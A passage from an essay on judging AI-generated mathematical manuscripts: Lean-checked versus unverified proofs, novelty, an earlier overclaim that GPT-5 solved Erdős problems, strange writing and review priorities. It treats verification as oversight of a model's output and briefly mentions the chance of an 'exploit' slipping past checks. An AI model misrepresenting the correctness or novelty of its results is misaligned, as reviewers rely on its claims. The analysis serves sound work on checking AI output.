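OpenAI had revealed even less in August, when it announced ten mathematical results from an internal version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results". The company said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI was more open about an earlier test. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company ran a model on all ten problems in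 a challenge set by outside mathematicians. Ten is a small sample, but OpenAI did not choose the problems and could not leave out the failures, so the results of such a test can be used to estimate a base rate.

### Formal proofs and new results

The manuscripts shouldn't all have the same prior. Infobae reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fakti cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

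An error in the reasoning is very unlikely when a result has a Lean proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem, since a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. But reading a statement and its definitions usually takes much less time than checking a long proof, so a Lean proof reduces inspection time as well as the prior probability of an exploit. For results without one, the overseer needs an expert in the field, who can take months or years to check a major claim.

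A correct proof may also not be new, and Lean can't detect that. OpenAI said that the problems behind its August results had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. The proofs were real, but people had used a flawed list to decide what counted as a discovery. An overseer who wants new theorems therefore needs separate priors for whether a result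 is true and whether it is new.

### Strange writing and ordinary errors

Some of the manuscripts certainly look strange to mathematicians. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, according to Infobae, and said that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. As a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". (Others had a better impression. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors.)

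Strangers who claim to have solved famous problems are nearly always wrong, so deleting such an email would be sensible. But these manuscripts come from a model that has also produced many computer-checked proofs, so unsolicited emails are a poor reference class for them. The checked proofs are also an imperfect reference class. A wrong proof can't pass in Lean, so the results without Lean proofs probably include a higher share of errors.

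The *Information Age* article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the release, described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence. A language model may well reject a real breakthrough because it looks like the many false claims in its training data, and nobody has measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol does this.

The error behind the withdrawals was a wrong sign, a common mistake among mathematicians. A reader looking for alien reasoning could easily have missed it. One error can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that unintelligible writing and mistaken mathematics may be largely unrelated here.

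The collection could help settle that question. Mathematicians could rate how strange each manuscript in a random sample looked, without knowing which had Lean proofs. The ratings of the formally proved results would give an estimate of $P(S \mid G)$ from solutions that nobody had picked for their strangeness. As reviewers found errors in the other manuscripts, the ratings of the flawed ones would gradually give an estimate of $P(S \mid E)$. The formally proved results may be simpler than the rest, so the comparison would have to allow for difficulty.

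How much checking a manuscript needs also depends on what someone wants to do with it. A mathematician looking for a promising idea loses perhaps a few days if the proof turns out to be wrong. One who builds a research programme on the result could lose years. Even if the chance of an error is the same, the first might reasonably go ahead while the second should wait for a review.

The loss also grows when results depend on one another, as the sign error showed. If each of five results has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, an argument that uses all five has only about a 77% chance of relying entirely on correct results. Reviewers with limited time could therefore start with the manuscripts that have no Lean proof and that many others rely on, even if they look ordinary.
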